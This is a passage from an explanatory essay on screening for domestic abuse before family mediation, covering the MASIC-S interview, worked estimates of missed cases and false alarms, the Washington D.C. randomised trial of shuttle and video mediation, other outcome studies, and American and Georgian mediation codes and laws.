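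Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 2 for both yelling and choking, while b is −1 for yelling and 2 for choking. Someone with an average history (θ = 0) would have an 88 per cent chance of reporting yelling and a 2 per cent chance of reporting choking. For someone with a very severe history (θ = 2), the chances would be almost 100 per cent and 50 per cent. A mediator trying to distinguish between these two people would therefore learn very little from a yes to yelling but a great deal from a yes to choking.

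For this reason the team dropped the questions about psychological, emotional and verbal abuse. So many people in mediation report such abuse that asking about it does little to identify the worst cases, and those who report it usually report other kinds of abuse as well. Applegate stresses, however, that it can do as much harm as violence. The team kept five questions about coercive control. The MASIC-S may therefore still detect a husband who keeps his wife from her friends, but it may miss one who only humiliates her every day, although she could be just as unable to bargain with him.

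Each yes scores one point, so a single shove counts as much as weekly choking. Interviewers therefore also record whether the person has suffered a severe or permanent injury and whether they are afraid now.

### Missed cases and false alarms

How many couples a service wrongly passes or flags depends partly on how common abuse is among those it sees. In the three clinics that Pokman and colleagues studied, one or both parties in 64 per cent of couples reported physical violence at some time in the relationship, and in 28 per cent in the past year. Rossi and colleagues cite a study of 965 divorcing couples in which the figure was about 60 per cent, close to the two thirds that Ballard and colleagues found in Indiana. Rossi and colleagues also cite a study that counted only parties who themselves named domestic violence as an issue, where the figure was 81 of 303 couples, or 27 per cent. Many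 of these people were poor or had come because a court or the law required it, so violence may be less common among couples who choose and pay for their own mediator.

Coercive control is harder to count. If a single controlling act counts as coercive control, nearly every couple in Pokman's study experienced it, and a mediator who refused all such couples would have almost no clients.

Pokman and colleagues found severe physical violence in 29 per cent of couples, which would be 290 couples in 1,000. Nobody knows how often the MASIC misses such cases, because there is no independent record of what happened at home, so the error rates in this worked example are assumptions.

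Screening in health care may offer a guide. Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify screening tool for detecting intimate partner violence among women veterans* (2013) reports that a short screen picked out 78 per cent of the women whom a longer questionnaire had identified as abused. The first column below assumes that a mediation service detects abuse at the same rate and wrongly flags 10 per cent of couples without abuse. The second assumes a more cautious service that flags couples on weaker evidence.

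| Among 1,000 couples | Assumed: finds 78%, wrongly flags 10% | Assumed: finds 90%, wrongly flags 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Severe violence found | 226 | 261 |
| Severe violence missed | 64 | 29 |
| Wrongly flagged | 71 | 213 |

The more cautious service finds 35 more couples with severe violence and wrongly flags 142 more of the others, or about four false alarms for each extra case. If flagging a couple means putting them in separate rooms, the extra false alarms seem well worth it. If it means sending them to court, the service would refuse mediation to 213 couples without severe violence, some of whom cannot afford a lawyer. If mediators relied on their own impressions and missed severe violence as often as the Indiana mediators missed violence in general, they would fail to detect about 160 of the 290 couples with severe violence, which is far worse than either service would do.

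False alarms make up a larger share of flagged couples when violence is rarer. Pokman and colleagues found severe violence in the past year in 12 per cent of couples. With the error rates in the first column, a service screening only for such violence would flag 182 couples in 1,000, and 88 of them, nearly half, would be false alarms.

### After a positive screen

A service that can only accept or refuse a couple has to choose between these errors, but a mediator usually has other options. Applegate's guidance for the MASIC-S ties them to the score:

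| Points out of 24 | Severe injury or current fear? | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Yes | Refer the person to a domestic violence advocate before deciding about mediation; no joint session in person |
| 1 to 9 | Yes | No joint session in person |
| 3 or more | No | Generally no joint session in person |
| 1 or 2 | No | The interviewer decides |
| 0 | No | A joint session may be suitable |

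The team based these thresholds on the experience of programmes that use a shortened MASIC, and may change them as research continues. Mediators can refer someone to an advocate at a lower score, and should do so readily, since a woman with nine points and a permanent injury falls just short of the compulsory referral.

If the couple mediate, a lawyer, an advocate or a friend can sit with the person who is afraid. She can arrive after her partner and leave before him, so that he cannot wait for her in the car park. Some people also need a guard or an exit that their partner cannot see. The mediator can keep the two apart throughout by using shuttle or video mediation, though whether these formats work well has to be judged from the outcome studies. BWJP's *SAFeR Mediation Discussion Guide*, a checklist from advocates, also suggests using an expert co-mediator, delaying the mediation, agreeing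 on a safe way to end it, and deciding beforehand which issues the couple will discuss.

That last measure might have helped Claire, who gave up £600 a month in child support in the invented case. If her answers had come to four points and she had said she was still afraid of Daniel, the mediator would not have put them in the same room. The mediator could also have proposed leaving child support to the court, so that Daniel would gain nothing by frightening Claire into giving it up during mediation. He could still have pressed her at home not to apply to the court, but an abuse service could help her with that more easily than a mediator could.

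Declining to mediate is the last option. A mediator might choose it if she thinks one party cannot decide freely even from a separate room, or that the danger is too great. In Michigan, if someone says they are in immediate danger, the interviewer stops the questions, ends the process safely and talks with them about how to stay safe.

### Declining without revealing a disclosure

If a husband learns that the mediator turned the couple away because of something his wife said, he may punish her for it. Applegate suggests telling him only that the mediator thinks a court should decide the case. If he asks why, the mediator can say that mediation does not work for every case and that, in her experience, this one is better suited to a judge. The mediator also should not tell the judge what anyone disclosed. If she has to report back, she should say only whether the couple should mediate and in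 what format.

The order of the interviews also helps to protect the wife. With a man and a woman, Applegate usually sees the woman first, because women report more fear, sexual violence and serious injury, unless there are signs that she is the more violent one. If the first interview rules out mediation, the interviewer can skip the questions about abuse with the husband and ask only for his account of the dispute and a few closing questions. In very dangerous cases she may not interview him at all. She avoids telling either spouse that everyone gets the same questions, because that would be untrue.

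In the script for the short interview, the interviewer tells the husband that his answers will help decide whether mediation takes place, when she has already decided that it will not. A mediator could avoid this falsehood by saying only that she talks to both parties before deciding how to proceed. But withholding the real reason seems justified when revealing it could get someone hurt.

The husband may still guess why the service refused the case. In Washington, at least one party had reported violence in 55 of the 63 cases that the officer kept out of joint sessions, so a husband who knew this could suspect that his wife had reported it. A refusal reveals less if the service tells everyone from the start that it turns some cases down, and if it also turns cases down for reasons other than violence, as the Washington officer did when someone was unwilling to mediate.

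### When the victim wants to mediate

A woman who has described serious abuse may still want to mediate. She may be unable to afford a trial, or dread talking about her marriage in open court. Perhaps she has handled her husband for years and thinks a judge would only make him angrier.

Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 600.1035*, a judge may not send a couple to mediation if one of them has a protection order against the other, unless the protected party asks for it. The state's protocol presumes that couples with a history of domestic violence should not mediate, but lets the mediator go ahead if the abused party wants to and mediation would be safe and effective. The protocol treats the abused party's wishes as the most important factor in that decision.

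Applegate similarly advises that a mediator should never make a frightened person mediate, but should not promise to mediate just because she asks. The wife can therefore refuse mediation on her own, but needs the mediator's agreement to go ahead.

One objection to refusing mediation to an abused woman who wants it is that this treats her as competent to decline mediation but not to choose it. The mediator overrules her because of what she said in a confidential interview, so she might reasonably regret having told the truth. If women come to expect this, those who most want to mediate will have a reason to hide the abuse, which would defeat the purpose of screening.

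The main argument for letting the mediator refuse is that the husband may have told the wife to say yes. As with Claire, her answer would sound the same whether or not he had. She may also underestimate the danger. If the mediator refuses by mistake, she loses money and time, and perhaps gets a worse hearing from a judge, but if the mediator accepts by mistake, she could end up with an agreement that gives a violent man her address and regular access to her children.

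This justifies treating yes and no differently, but not refusing every woman with a high score. Rossi and colleagues say nobody had shown that keeping violent couples out of mediation leaves them better off. Before declining, a mediator should therefore be able to say what would go wrong for this particular woman, even with separate rooms, a lawyer beside her and time to think. BWJP's checklist can help, since it covers how the abuse affects her autonomy, her judgement and the information she has, and whether the other party will deal fairly. If the only worry is that she does not know what the house is worth, the remedy is a valuation, but if she says she could not refuse him anything, even through a lawyer, the mediator has good reason to decline.

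### Whether screening takes sides

Some mediators object that screening ends their neutrality before mediation begins. By the first session, they may have identified one person as the primary victim, arranged for an advocate to sit beside her, and heard accusations the other person doesn't know about. According to Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, most mediators agree that they should take abuse into account when planning a case, but they agree less about whether to screen every case systematically.

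Screening everyone is more even-handed than screening only when the mediator suspects abuse. A mediator who screens on suspicion has to judge from appearances who is a victim and who is an abuser, and by asking she reveals her suspicion to the couple. If she asks both parties in every case the same questions, she singles no one out. Seeing women first does treat the sexes differently, but it affects only the order of the interviews unless she rules out mediation after the first one.

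A mediator can also put a couple in separate rooms and remain neutral about the terms, since separating them does not decide who keeps the house. Even Stulberg let a mediator withdraw from an immoral agreement, and refusing to start is a smaller step. The Michigan protocol warns that a mediator's neutrality may encourage an abuser to think that his behaviour is acceptable. If a mediator hears that a husband has beaten his wife and chooses to carry on as usual, that choice benefits the husband.

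The objection is stronger regarding fairness to the accused. In the Washington trial, both interviews consisted mainly of questions about what the other person had done, partly so that nobody would incriminate themselves in a legal setting. A man whose wife says he choked her will therefore not hear the accusation or have a chance to deny it. If he is innocent, he may spend the mediation in a separate room without knowing why, and the mediator may trust him less.

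A judge could not rule against a husband without letting him hear the accusation against him. But a mediator does not rule on anything, and if she keeps the accusation from the court, he cannot lose his children because of it. He loses the chance to talk with his wife in the same room, which he had no right to if she did not want it. Screening becomes much less fair to him if the mediator lets the accusation influence how she handles the terms, for example by pressing him harder than his wife to give way over money. A power-balancing mediator might do this on purpose, even though he has never heard the accusation. Non-directive mediators do not press either party, so they can screen for abuse with less risk of being unfair to him.

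## How mediated cases with abuse turn out

Until a few years ago, the Superior Court in Washington, D.C. sent couples back to a judge instead of letting them mediate if screening had revealed serious abuse. Staff began to question this policy around 2010, according to *New Services for Families in the DC Superior Court* (Applegate, Adams and colleagues, 2019). They wondered whether abused people were incapable of negotiating, whether mediation led to coerced agreements, and whether it was any less safe than court. Nobody had compared mediation with court in a randomised trial, so the court ran one with a team that included the researchers who developed the MASIC screening interview.

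### The Washington trial

Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence (IPV) and Family Dispute Resolution*, report on 196 cases in which one or both parents had described high levels of abuse. The researchers randomly assigned 67 cases to court, 64 to shuttle mediation and 65 to video mediation. Both parents had to consent independently, knowing they had a two-thirds chance of mediation.

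Shack (2021), in *For Family Cases Involving Reports of Intimate Partner Violence*, reports that the researchers excluded families with an open child abuse case or in immediate danger. They also excluded parents who lived too far away, were in prison, had a pending criminal case that would interfere, or were too ill to mediate, for example with acute psychosis. Same-sex couples were too few to study. The trial therefore covers serious abuse, but not the most urgent cases.

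In the shuttle cases, the parents never saw or spoke to each other. In the video cases, the parents and the mediator each sat in a separate room of the same building and could see and hear one another on screen. The mediator took regular breaks to ask each parent whether they wanted to continue, and could switch to sound only or speak to one parent alone. Parents could turn off their own video at any time. Mediators held private video meetings in 72 per cent of these cases, sometimes because a parent was behaving badly.

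The building had guards, a metal detector and panic buttons. Parents arrived and left at different times, and staff walked them to and from their rooms. The mediators helped the parents settle custody, parenting time and support, but never tried to establish whether the abuse had happened.

The mediators had worked mostly in joint sessions. In *Preparing Mediators to Mediate Cases Reporting High IPV*, Applegate, Beck and colleagues (2021) describe how the team wrote a manual on abuse and on how to run each format, trained the mediators in person for two days, and then held monthly telephone meetings to discuss cases and keep everyone to the manual. They think this preparation helped make parents safe and satisfied. It probably did, but every mediator in the trial was trained, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the guards or the separate rooms.

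### Results when the process ended

Parents felt safer and less afraid in mediation than in court, and they were more satisfied with the process. Cases that went to court took three times as long to reach a final resolution. The researchers also read the document that finally settled each case, whether it was a mediated agreement or a court order:

| Result | Mediation | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who thought the process was right for their case | 87% | 76% |
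| Documents that dealt with how the parents would communicate | 56% | 31% |
| Documents that limited arguments in front of the children | 44% | 14% |
| Documents that limited passing messages through a child | 35% | 10% |

*The mediation column combines shuttle and video cases.*

These details could matter to a frightened mother, since messages and handovers of the children give a former partner regular chances to threaten her. But a promise to limit arguments protects her only if he keeps it. Stronger measures, such as supervised handovers, were about equally common in both groups.

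The researchers found no significant differences in legal custody (who makes the major decisions about a child), physical custody (where the child lives) or parenting time. This is some evidence against Grillo's prediction that mediation would leave women worse off, but it is weaker than it looks because most of the mediations produced no agreement. *Parents reporting partner violence* (Jiang, Applegate and colleagues, 2023) reports that 98 cases started mediation and 68 per cent of them did not reach agreement. That leaves about 31 mediated agreements from the 129 cases assigned to mediation. The couples who did not agree went back to court, so many of the documents in the mediation group were also court orders, which would have hidden much of any change that mediation made to the terms.

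The trial was also small. The smallest difference that a comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, by the usual standard of significance, is roughly

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the share of cases with a particular result and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. If half of the cases ended in joint legal custody, comparing 67 court cases with 129 mediation cases would reliably detect only a difference of about 21 percentage points. Mediation could have cost one mother in ten her preferred arrangement without the researchers noticing.

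Even if mediated and court-ordered terms were identical, that would show only that mediation was no worse than this court. Abusive fathers often win custody from judges, so matching what a judge would order is a low standard for protecting an abused mother.

Shuttle mediation led to agreement in 43 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for video mediation. Mediators also preferred shuttle mediation, which they thought was appropriate in 90 per cent of the cases where they used it, compared with 78 per cent for video. Parents rated the two about equally. Some mediators liked video because parents could express their feelings to each other directly. Some parents liked shuttle mediation because they could think about a proposal without interruption.

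Some of the mediators also said that, once a session had begun, cases with abuse seemed little different from others. This may mean that the precautions worked. But mediators elsewhere have often failed to notice abuse, so this impression is not very reassuring.

### One year later

Holtzworth-Munroe, Applegate and colleagues (2021), in *Intimate Partner Violence and Family Dispute Resolution*, followed up the parents after a year. By then, parents who had gone to court were as satisfied with the process as those who had mediated. The two groups did not differ significantly in continuing abuse, conflict between the parents, the quality of their parenting, or how well the parents and children were doing. Court records showed no significant difference in how often parents reopened the family case or faced charges over further abuse.

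The groups did differ in two ways. Parents who had gone to court reported more social support than those who had mediated, and parents in the video group reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the abuse than those in the shuttle group. Seeing and hearing an abusive former partner for several hours could plausibly increase these symptoms. But the researchers tested many outcomes, and a few differences will usually turn up by chance.

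The main result is that neither mediation nor court was clearly better. This counts against the view that mediation is always dangerous after serious abuse, but the groups were so small that the trial could have missed a real rise in violence.

An average can also hide different effects on different couples. Jiang and colleagues divided the cases by what had happened in mediation. Parents who had reached an agreement felt safer and less upset at the time than the others. A year later, they were more satisfied and had fewer court orders. Parents who had tried and failed to agree were less satisfied, reported more harassment by the other parent, and had less social support at the follow-up.

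Failing to agree may have caused some of this harm, for example by angering a parent who had expected to get his way. But it is at least as likely that the couples who failed to agree had worse problems to begin with. The researchers assigned couples to mediation at random but could not control which couples agreed, so the results cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, a mediation service should plan for parents who leave without an agreement, since they were the majority in Washington.

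Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues stress that the trial does not support ordering abused people to mediate, because everyone in it was willing to try. They also say that the results may not apply to places with less security or training and provide no evidence about joint sessions. Every couple who mediated had protections that an ordinary joint session lacks.

The trial also doesn't settle the argument between power-balancing and transformative mediators, because it compared formats rather than mediators' styles. In both formats, the mediator or the court controlled how the parents communicated. The results might have been quite different with a non-directive mediator who left that to the couple, or with a power-balancing mediator who pressed for fairer terms.

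### Threats, violence and settlement

In *Safety, Satisfaction, and Settlement in Domestic Relations Mediations*, Raines, Choi and colleagues (2016) surveyed family mediation participants with and without a history of abuse. Verbal threats to harm the other party reduced the chance of settlement more than past physical violence did.

There are several possible reasons. A woman whose partner has threatened her may not trust him to keep an agreement, or may want a judge's order that the police can enforce. A man who makes threats may also be less willing to compromise. A settlement rate doesn't show which partner refused to settle, but the finding is a good reason for screeners to take threats seriously even when nobody has been hit.

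Rossi, Holtzworth-Munroe and Applegate (2015), in *Does Level of Intimate Partner Violence and Abuse Predict the Content*, review the earlier studies. None found that abused couples settled more often than others, as might be expected if fear usually made people sign. Among 241 cases at an Indiana clinic, 45 per cent of those with evidence of violence reached full agreement, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. Among 304 couples in Ohio, the figures were 22 and 34 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Wissler (1999), in *Family Law Mediation*, found that a history of violence made no difference to settlement in Maine and Ohio, and that people who had experienced it did not feel compelled to settle.

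This is evidence that many abused people can refuse an offer in mediation. It does not show that all of them can, because a settlement rate combines those who hold out with those who give in. A woman may also say she did not feel compelled because the mediator did not pressure her, even though her husband did.

Settlement is therefore a poor measure of success in these cases. If an abused mother leaves without a deal, the mediation counts as a failure, even though she may have had good reason to use her right to leave. The terms that people accepted are a better measure.

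### What the agreements and court files contain

Connie Beck, a psychologist who also worked on the Washington trial, led a study of 965 couples in Pima County, Arizona, where the court required parents to try mediation. The National Institute of Justice's *Mandatory Divorce Custody Mediation and Intimate Partner Violence* (2018) reports that the more abuse a couple had reported, the less likely they were to reach an agreement. When they did, the terms rarely restricted contact between the parents or either parent's time with the children. Only about half of the agreements between couples with the most severe abuse contained restrictions.

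Whether or not there had been abuse, the most common arrangement was for the children to live mainly with their mother and for both parents to share legal custody. Courts rarely made findings of domestic violence, but the files that had one contained more safety restrictions. Victims of severe abuse often left mediation without an agreement and went back to court to get restrictions. Refusing to settle kept open their chance of a safer order.

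Sixty-two per cent of the couples returned to court, though a small group accounted for most of the visits. The study followed couples well beyond the end of mediation, but it did not randomly assign them to mediation or court, so it cannot show whether mediation caused the weak protections. Without a formal finding of violence, judges might have ordered similar protections.

Rossi and colleagues looked more closely at 71 agreements from an Indiana law school's clinic. Couples who reported more abuse by the man were more likely to agree to share legal custody. This gives an abusive father a say in his child's schooling and medical care, and so some control over the mother. Perhaps the most controlling men insisted on it, or their partners conceded it to get something they needed more, such as having the child live with them. The level of abuse also predicted the agreements' terms on handovers,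 communication and safety restrictions, so at least some of these couples were dealing with their problems. Seventy-one agreements are too few for firm conclusions about so many different terms.

Rossi and colleagues describe an older Texas study with similarly mixed results. Richard Mathis and Zoe Tanner found that 17 per cent of couples reporting violence agreed to restrict one parent's visits, compared with 3 per cent of other couples. But 57 per cent of those reporting violence agreed to share or split physical custody, which can mean years of regular contact.

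In San Diego, under the rules that Grillo had criticised, a mediator made a recommendation to the judge if the parents failed to agree. For *Mandatory Custody Mediation* (2003), Saccuzzo, Johnson and Koen read 400 mediators' reports in court files from cases filed in 1996, half of them with evidence of domestic violence and half without. In 123 cases a parent had alleged violence on the current screening form, but in 57 per cent of those the mediator did not address the alleged violence in the report.

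Mediators made much the same recommendations whether or not there was evidence of violence. Where legal custody was in dispute, they advised sharing it in 91 per cent of cases with such evidence and 90 per cent of those without. They recommended that the mother have more than three quarters of the child's time in 35 per cent of cases with evidence of violence and 40 per cent of those without. In 70 cases where the father was clearly the violent parent, all but four of the mediators' plans gave him time with the children, and 13 gave him more than 40 per cent of the children's time. Mediators often did not realise how much time they were recommending, because the summary figures they wrote for the judge did not match their detailed plans.

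One family came back to mediation three times. At the first mediation, the parents agreed that the father would see his children only under supervision. At the second, the mediator thought he seemed "insightful and understanding" and allowed him to see them alone. When he brought them back from the first unsupervised visit, he assaulted their mother in front of them.

These mediators were steering the outcome, so their reports are not evidence against mediators who refuse to steer it. The reports do show that a mediator with the power to protect an abused parent might not use it. The researchers studied only cases where mediation had failed, so the files cannot show what frightened parents agreed to.

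### Unequal results in small claims

Monetary outcomes are easier to compare than custody outcomes because researchers can divide what a person got by what they asked for. A $1,000 claim settled for $600, for example, gives 0.6. LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, did this for small claims in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. They compared 312 cases that a judge had decided with 154 that ended in a mediated payment. None was a divorce, but they provide a rare direct test of whether social advantage leads to better terms.

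| Person making the claim | Average received in court, per dollar claimed | Average received in mediation, per dollar claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | $0.74 | $0.71 |
| Anglo women | $0.60 | $0.69 |
| Minority men | $0.55 | $0.40 |
| Minority women | $0.65 | $0.46 |

*"Anglo" means white and not Hispanic. Most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.*

Much of the gap came from differences between the cases. For example, Anglo men were more likely to be collecting business debts, which usually brought in a larger share of the claim. After LaFree and Rack allowed for such differences, ethnicity and gender no longer had a significant effect in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 cents less per dollar claimed than Anglo men. Minority women received about 15 cents less, but that difference could have been due to chance.

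The mediators' own ethnicity seemed to matter. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants averaged 72 cents per dollar claimed and minority claimants 37. With two minority mediators, the averages were 61 and 50 cents, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The programme had trained all its mediators not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court might do, but this did not stop two Anglo mediators from favouring one side when a Hispanic man claimed for vandalism by his Anglo neighbours. The neighbours had already confessed to most of it, yet the mediators described the man as "rigid and authoritarian" and concentrated on helping the neighbours work out what they wanted.

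The study gives less support to the feminist critics' claims about women. As claimants, Anglo women did no worse than Anglo men, and as respondents they paid somewhat less in mediation. LaFree and Rack warn that divorce might be different, and point out that some of these women were lawyers collecting debts who chose mediation because they expected to recover more. Bernard (2008), in *Minorities, Mediation and Method*, later studied 125 small-claims mediations involving minorities in another city and suggested that gender might matter more than ethnicity.

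The Albuquerque comparison also has gaps. Either side could refuse to mediate, and the analysis left out mediations that ended without agreement or with something other than money. Some minority claimants may have accepted less money because they cared more about an apology, a repair or good relations with the other person. Minority claimants settled for something other than money about twice as often as Anglos did, and were more satisfied when they did.

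### Why satisfaction says little about fairness

In the same Albuquerque research, Hermann, LaFree and colleagues found that minority women were the most satisfied with mediation, although they tended to receive less when they made claims and pay more when others claimed against them (*MetroCourt Project Final Report*, 1993). White women paid less in mediation and were the least satisfied.

One Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sought payment for a silver belt buckle that an Anglo businessman had damaged. She settled without getting the money. She told the researchers "I was not happy with it" and said she had not been comfortable confronting him. She also said she was "very satisfied" with the outcome. Perhaps she was satisfied because she had avoided a confrontation, which is a real benefit, but her answer does not show that she was treated fairly.

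Fear makes such answers even harder to interpret. Besides being relieved to get home unhurt, a wife may say she is satisfied because she worries that her husband will find out what she told the researcher.

Satisfaction rates also usually combine both parties. In an invented example, 100 couples mediate and 20 wives give in because they are afraid. All 20 of their husbands are satisfied, and 12 of the wives say they are too, out of relief. If 80 per cent of the people in the other 80 couples are satisfied, the overall rate is 80 per cent, the same as if no wife had been afraid. Reporting husbands and wives separately would help, but the 12 relieved wives would still count as successes.

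Raines and colleagues cite a review in which 60 to 80 per cent of people were satisfied with mediation, compared with 30 to 50 per cent with court. The surveys Rosenberg relied on also found mediation more popular than court. We cannot tell from such figures whether the minority who were abused got fair terms.

In the Washington trial, parents who had mediated were more satisfied with the process than those in the court group, but no more satisfied with the outcome. The researchers questioned the mediation group as soon as mediation ended, even if the case was not settled, but the court group only after the judge had finished. Some of the early difference in satisfaction may therefore have come from asking one group after a few hours of mediation and the other after months of litigation.

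Researchers can learn more by comparing the agreement's terms with what a court would probably have ordered, asking each person privately whether they felt able to refuse, and checking later for violence. Court records are also useful, but they can mislead in the same way as reported satisfaction. A mother who never goes back to court may have an agreement that works, or she may be too frightened to complain that her former husband is breaking it.

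### No outcome study of transformative mediation after abuse

No published study appears to have examined how abused spouses fare in transformative mediation. Bush and Folger's claim that this kind of mediation carries only a slight risk of injustice is therefore untested in the cases where critics doubt it most. The Postal Service research concerned coworkers, and none of the studies of divorcing couples compared transformative mediators with others.

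The closest evidence comes from restorative justice, in which victims and offenders discuss the harm and how to repair it, often face to face. Hudson and Berger (2026), in *Restorative Justice Processes and Intimate Partner Violence*, reviewed qualitative studies of its use after partner violence. Some victims gained a stronger voice and felt empowered, which is close to what Bush and Folger hope for. The review also found risks from unequal power, reliving the trauma, and unskilled facilitators who gave victims too little care or information. But participants in restorative justice discuss the violence openly, while a couple in transformative mediation may never mention it.

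Washington's video sessions kept the direct conversation that recognition depends on. Parents in these sessions reached agreement half as often as those in shuttle mediation, but this would not trouble Bush and Folger, who do not aim at settlement. They should be more concerned that the video group had a higher rate of post-traumatic symptoms a year later, although this may be a chance result and the trial did not test their method. If the conversation itself does lasting harm to some abused parents, letting them decide what to say in it may not be enough to protect them.

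## What laws and professional standards require

Professional codes and national laws limit how far a mediator may defer to an abused party, though outcome studies have not settled how far is safe. American mediators have a general code for all disputes and a stricter one for family disputes.

### The general code and the family code

The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) is the general code of the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. It defines self-determination as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision" based on free and informed choices, but states that a mediator "cannot personally ensure" that anyone's choice is free. A mediator who becomes aware of domestic abuse must take "appropriate steps", which can include ending the mediation. The code does not explicitly require mediators to look for abuse, and it does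 not mention grossly unfair terms.

The general code is still in use. In a 2025 notice, *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, the Pennsylvania Bar Association endorses it and encourages every mediator in the state to follow it.

The family code goes further. Under the American Bar Association's *ABA Model Standards of Practice for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2001), mediators should make a reasonable effort to screen for abuse, and should consider stopping if the parties are about to sign an "unconscionable" agreement, roughly one so unfair that it shocks the conscience. The 2025 revision by AFCC and the association's family lawyers is firmer:

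| | General code, 2005 | Family code, 2001 | Family code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for abuse | No explicit duty | Should make a reasonable effort to screen | Must screen each party separately, and keep watching for abuse |
| Unconscionable terms | Not mentioned | Should consider stopping | Should stop |
| A party exploiting the process | Must take appropriate steps if conduct puts the code's standards at risk | Should consider stopping if a party seeks an "unfair advantage" | Should stop if a party seeks "an advantage" |
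| A party withholding information | No specific rule | No specific ground for stopping | Should stop if the other party needs it to decide |

*"Must" stands for the codes' "shall", which leaves the mediator no discretion. "Should" allows exceptions only for very strong reasons.*

The change from "should consider stopping" to "should stop" matters because a mediator could comply with the 2001 version by considering whether to stop and then continuing. Oddly, the new version also drops the word "unfair". The drafters presumably still meant unfair advantage, since most people negotiate to gain some advantage and a mediator who took the new wording literally would end nearly every session.

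The 2025 code also contains a stronger rule, which requires a mediator to suspend or end the process if she reasonably believes that a party is unable or unwilling to take part "safely and effectively". This is the clearest statement in either code of when a mediator must stop deferring to the parties, and it depends on the party's condition rather than the terms of the settlement.

Neither code has the force of law until a court or regulator adopts it. The Vermont Judiciary's *Vermont Superior Court Family Mediation Program Standards of Practice*, for example, apply to any mediator who takes a case through that programme. The general code warns mediators that it might be seen as setting a standard of care, so a party suing a mediator for negligence might rely on it. The 2001 family code, however, says it is not meant to create standards of liability.

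The 2025 revision also has only partial backing within the American Bar Association. The councils of the bar association's family law and dispute resolution sections endorsed it before February 2026. The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts' *2025 Revision of the Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025) reported that the bar association's policy-making body, the House of Delegates, would consider approving it that month. The American Bar Association's *Daily Journal* (2026) for that meeting lists no resolution on it.

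### Stopping an agreement that both parties want

When Claire gave up £600 a month in the invented case, her mediator already knew that Daniel had hit her. The general code therefore requires the mediator to take appropriate steps, but she has to decide what those steps are. Under the 2025 family code, she must already have asked Claire in private whether Claire would be safe and able to make her own decisions. If the mediator comes to believe during the session that Claire is making decisions out of fear, she must suspend or end it.

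The terms alone might not be enough to stop the session. Neither version of the family code defines "unconscionable". *Safeguarding Self-Determination in Family Mediation* (Chitashvili, 2025) suggests mediators watch for two kinds of alarming injustice: agreements made under threat of violence, and terms so unfair that no reasonable person would accept them. If Daniel has threatened Claire, their agreement is of the first kind. But a reasonable person might give up £600 a month to get away from a violent man, so a mediator who doesn't know about the threat could think the terms acceptable.

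The wife who hopes for £500 and settles for £450 is even less likely to benefit from this rule. Getting half of what a judge would order is a bad bargain, but few people would call it unconscionable. Other parts of the 2025 code would help her more. The mediator should tell the couple that an independent lawyer ought to review the agreement, and should offer them time to think before they sign. If only the husband has a lawyer in the room, the mediator should consider the imbalance and may pause or end the session. These measures would give the wife a good chance of learning that a judge would order £900, though she could still decline to see a lawyer.

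The rule on withheld information partly answers Bush and Folger's objection about the hidden savings account. Under the code, a mediator who discovers that a husband is withholding something his wife needs to know must stop the mediation.

Stopping a mediation conflicts with a party's self-determination if she is safe and well informed and wants terms that the mediator finds appalling, but there is little conflict if she is signing out of fear. The 2025 code gives the parties the right to decide on agreements at every stage, but it also requires the mediator to refuse to help them conclude some of those agreements.

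A mediator who withdraws does not have to propose better terms. The couple can sign the same agreement elsewhere or go to court. Stulberg would have let a mediator withdraw, but Bush and Folger's mediators would find the rule harder to accept.

One duty in the family code concerns the outcome. Mediators must help parents write parenting plans that protect the physical safety and psychological wellbeing of the parents and children. According to AFCC's commentary, a plan made after coercive control has to limit the opportunities for further abuse, and the usual forms of shared parenting may be unsuitable. If parents calmly agreed to hand over their children at the mother's front door, a mediator could not ignore a history of assaults there just because nobody had raised it.

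### Ending a session without exposing anyone

Under the 2025 code, the mediator tells the parties before they start that she or either party may end the mediation at any time and "for any reason". If she later stops to protect Claire, Daniel has already heard that she might stop without giving a reason. The code also directs her to end the mediation in a way that reduces the risk of harm afterwards.

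The general code limits what a mediator can say to protect Claire. It bars mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact during a mediation. This may rule out the falsehood in Applegate's screening script, which lets the husband think the decision is still open. The code deliberately does not define when a mediation begins, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a screening interview.

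Lawyers who mediate have further duties of honesty. The New York State Bar Association's *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518* argues that they cannot exaggerate in the ways that professional rules allow a lawyer arguing for a client, because people rely on a mediator to be neutral. Keeping quiet about Claire's disclosure is safer than inventing a reason. The general code forbids the mediator to pass on what Claire said in a private session without her consent.

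### Georgia's ban on court mediation

Laws can remove the mediator's choice about whether to take a case. In the country of Georgia, Chitashvili reports, the civil procedure code bars court-annexed mediation in cases involving domestic violence or violence against women. Her main reason is that a frightened victim cannot negotiate freely, so a compromise with her abuser may really be a capitulation.

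The Parliament of Georgia's *On Mediation* (2019), the country's general mediation law, also bases mediation on self-determination and the equality of the parties. A party can normally refuse to continue at any stage. The mediator can end the process by declaring that continuing would be unreasonable, but only after consulting the parties. Consulting them together could be difficult if one is afraid of the other, so the mediator would be wise to speak to each separately, which the law allows.

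If violence comes to light during a court mediation in Georgia, Chitashvili thinks the mediator must stop the mediation and notify the court, even if the mediator has only a reasonable suspicion based on what one party said in confidence. Chitashvili infers this duty, which the mediation law does not state directly, from that law's exceptions to confidentiality and from other Georgian laws. The exceptions allow disclosure when it is necessary to protect someone's life, health or freedom, or a child's best interests, but the mediator must disclose no more than that purpose needs.

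A duty to notify the court could bring help to a woman in danger, but it could also discourage her from telling the mediator anything. Applegate instead advises mediators not to tell the judge what anyone disclosed. Which approach is safer probably depends on what the court does next and whether the husband finds out before anyone has protected her.

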